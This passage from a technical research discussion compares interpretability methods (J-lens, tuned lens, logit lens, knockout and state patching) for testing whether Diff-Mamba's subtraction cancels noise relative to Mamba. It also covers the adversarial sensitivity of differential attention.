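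Two-step questions allow a further check. To answer "Where is the apple?", a model may first find who is carrying it and then where that person is. If a J-lens on Diff-Mamba ranks "Mary" highly at layer 20 and "kitchen" only at layer 30, a tuned lens that gives "kitchen" a high probability at layer 10 is probably not showing an answer the model has already retrieved. Wang and Reid's J-lenses for Mamba suggest that the method carries over to recurrent models.

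### Doubts about the J-lens

The J-lens can't settle every disagreement between lenses. Its readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack interpretable concepts or the lens fails to read them. The published gap between Mamba and Diff-Mamba was largest in early layers, where the J-lens may be no more reliable than the tuned lens.

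One independent attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2 found no advantage over the logit lens. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This agrees with the Claude results, where the J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. More damagingly, the J-lens did worse in the small model on tokens one to five positions ahead, where its averaging over later positions should help. But the replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

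The same experiment showed that scoring lenses by rank can be misleading. Keeping only the largest 1% of the J-lens's weights made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, the altered lens produced only nine different top tokens, all common fillers such as commas. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by favouring them regardless of what the hidden state contains.

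An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work found the J-lens useful for generating hypotheses but less suited to confirming them. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and averaging makes each concept's direction inexact. These errors probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an inexact direction leaves part of the concept behind. The reviewer's team still reproduced a number of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts, and the reviewer found the experiments that swapped concepts in multi-step questions especially convincing.

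According to the review, versions of the J-lens limited to a single position also only mildly outperformed the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's measured lead comes from including later positions. This complicates the comparison with the tuned lens, which is trained only on the next token at the current position. Some of the difference between the two may come from what each lens is meant to predict, rather than from one being causal and the other correlational.

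Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, blur that distinction further. They show that if the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit:

average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f maps a hidden state to the average of the final states from that position onwards. In a simple case, h is a single number and the later layers cube it. If h has a standard normal distribution, the average slope of h³ and the slope of the best-fitting straight line are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1.

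For normally distributed states, averaging causal effects and fitting correlations can give the same matrix. The proof treats the final states as a function of one hidden state, but in real text they also depend on other positions, whose hidden states correlate with this one. A regression includes the effects of those correlations in its fit, while the Jacobian holds the other positions fixed, so the J-lens captures causal effects somewhat better than a regression does even in the normal case.

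Yan and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-normal hidden states shrank towards the final layer, which may explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Building the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions made it better at recovering intermediate concepts. A J-lens on a transformer and one on Mamba may therefore reflect very different kinds of position, which would make their readings hard to compare directly.

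It helps to test a lens on a system whose internal variables the researcher knows. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does this with a small transformer and a Bayes filter, an algorithm that updates the probabilities of hidden causes. It compares the J-lens directions with the directions that encode each variable and those that decode it. Researchers could run the same check on Mamba and Diff-Mamba by training small models of each on a similar task.

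### Whether subtraction cancels noise

Schneider and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why the differential approach works. They hypothesize that irrelevant text leaves similar traces in the outputs of the two Mamba blocks, M₁ and M₂, and that subtraction cancels these traces and leaves the needle clearer. A higher needle probability fits this hypothesis, but it also fits the possibility that M₂ simply gives the layer more useful features.

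Subtraction reduces noise only under a certain condition. Suppose that changing the filler in a text produces a variance of 1 in each block's output along some direction, and that the two variations have a correlation of ρ. The variance of M₁ − λM₂ is then

1 + λ² − 2λρ

This is below 1, the variance of M₁ alone, only if ρ is greater than λ/2. With λ = 0.8, the correlation has to exceed 0.4. It is easy to measure by running the model on texts with the same facts but different filler and recording both outputs. If the correlation is below 0.4 in every Diff-Mamba layer, the noise-cancelling account is wrong for that model. The needle's trace must also differ between the blocks, or subtraction would cancel it too.

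Setting λ to zero in one trained layer at a time gives later layers a kind of input that did not occur in training, so accuracy could drop for that reason alone. A safer intervention keeps the subtraction but changes what the layer subtracts. M₂'s output could be replaced with its average over many texts, or with its output on a text that has the same facts in the same positions but different filler. The table gives the noise variance that each option would produce with λ = 0.8.

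| Correlation ρ between the blocks' noise | Unchanged layer | M₂ replaced by its average | M₂ taken from the other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |

Replacing M₂'s output with its output from the other text keeps the information about the facts but breaks the match between its noise and M₁'s. Replacing it with the average removes both the information and the match. If subtraction works by cancelling noise, the output from the other text should do more damage than the average, and the damage should grow with the amount of filler. If M₂ mainly supplies useful features, the average should do more damage. In the converted model from the lens experiment, this test applies only to layers 37 to 48, because the other layers contain no subtraction.

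### Blocking the distractors

If distractors make Mamba's hidden states noisy, then blocking them from reaching the answer position should help Mamba more than it helps Diff-Mamba. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to block tokens. The method calculates the implicit attention weight of an earlier token in a Mamba layer's output and sets it to zero for chosen pairs of tokens.

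Endy and colleagues tested 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all their models completed correctly. They blocked information from flowing from one group of tokens to the last token, in nine consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the later middle layers consistently lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The words for the relation ("is owned by") mattered most in early layers of GPT-2 but only in later layers of the Mamba models. Such a difference in depth could make the lens curves of two architectures differ even if the architectures were equally noisy.

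For a needle task, the researcher would block each distractor sentence from influencing the answer position and record the change in the needle's log-odds. In Diff-Mamba, the block has to apply to both M₁ and M₂, or the layer would still subtract the distractor's trace. Blocking an equal number of filler tokens gives a baseline. Blocking the needle should sharply lower the log-odds in any model that retrieves it.

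A rise in the right answer's probability after blocking a token doesn't prove that the token was noise, so the filler baseline is essential. In Mamba-1, Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's contribution to its own output in the last nine layers, and the probability of the right answer jumped to nearly 1, however low it had been. They have no explanation for this.

With this method, a distractor's content can still reach the answer through any token in between, and the short convolution in each Mamba block also lets it pass through the next few words. Closing these routes requires blocking the distractor from all later tokens, as Sharma and colleagues did in an earlier study of Mamba, and extending the blocking a few tokens past the sentence. Blocking only one layer may show little, because the information can pass through several. Blocking nine layers covered 37.5% of the smallest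 models, which was too much to locate an effect, but it would cover only 19% of a 48-layer model.

### Replacing states between runs

Copying a hidden state from one run into another tests whether the state contains the answer in a form that the model uses. For example, two texts might differ only in whether Mary is in the kitchen or the garden. The researcher copies the hidden state after layer ℓ, at the answer position, from the "kitchen" run into the "garden" run. If the output moves towards "kitchen", later layers can use what the state contains. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve to compare with the lens's. If the lens favours "kitchen" from layer 5 but copying has no effect before layer 20, the early reading probably has little to do with how the model answers.

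The researcher can also copy only the part of the state that the lens reads. Barez and colleagues describe this for probes, where the researcher replaces only the component along the probe's directions. In Mamba, if the copy has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the recurrent states of later layers still contain "garden" and may override the copied state. Copying those recurrent states as well shows whether they do.

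Swapping recurrent states between runs tests the noise hypothesis more directly. The researcher can run the facts without filler and save every layer's recurrent state just before the question. Because Mamba's memory has a fixed size, the researcher can then use the saved state to replace the one in a run with thousands of tokens of filler. If filler spoils Mamba's memory, accuracy should rise towards its level on short texts. Diff-Mamba should gain less if its memory was already cleaner.

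The result would also show where subtraction can help. Diff-Mamba subtracts the outputs of its blocks after their recurrent states have already absorbed the filler. This subtraction can give the next layer cleaner input, but it can't restore a fact that a recurrent state has lost. If clean recurrent states help both models equally, Diff-Mamba's better retrieval probably doesn't come from protecting its recurrent states from filler.

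### Less noise and robustness

It is tempting to infer that a less noisy model is also more robust. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, give reasons to doubt this. They analyse how much differential attention changes when someone slightly alters the input. Relative to the first attention map alone, the squared sensitivity of the difference is

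1 + λ²k² − 2λk cos θ

where k is the second map's sensitivity divided by the first's, and θ is the angle between their gradients with respect to the input. This is the noise formula again, with cos θ in place of the correlation. If λ = 0.8 and k = 1, a change that moves both maps in the same way has only 0.2 times its usual effect. One that moves them in opposite ways has 1.8 times its usual effect. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite responses, because the maps must differ on relevant tokens for subtraction to sharpen the focus.

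They tested this on image classifiers with attacks that search for the most harmful small change to an image. Single-layer models with differential attention were easier to fool than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, models whose λ started at 0.5 and 0.8 classified unaltered images almost equally well, at 86% and 87%. But changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 fooled the first model in 41% of attempts and the second in 85%. When λ started at 0.95, the rate was only 42%, so stronger subtraction doesn't always make a model easier to fool.

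As Takahashi and colleagues added layers, up to 12, the smallest attacks succeeded less often against the differential models, until these models were more robust than ordinary ones. They attribute this to repeated noise cancellation. Attacks four times as large still succeeded nearly every time against both designs.

These results come from attention-based vision and vision-language models, so they don't show that Diff-Mamba is fragile. But the same algebra applies to M₁ − λM₂ before normalisation. Filler taken from books isn't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for words that move M₁ and M₂ in opposite directions. A direct test would replace the same number of filler words either at random or by searching for the most harmful replacements, and compare how much accuracy Mamba and Diff-Mamba lose in each case. Diff-Mamba could lose less than Mamba under random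 replacement but more under the search.
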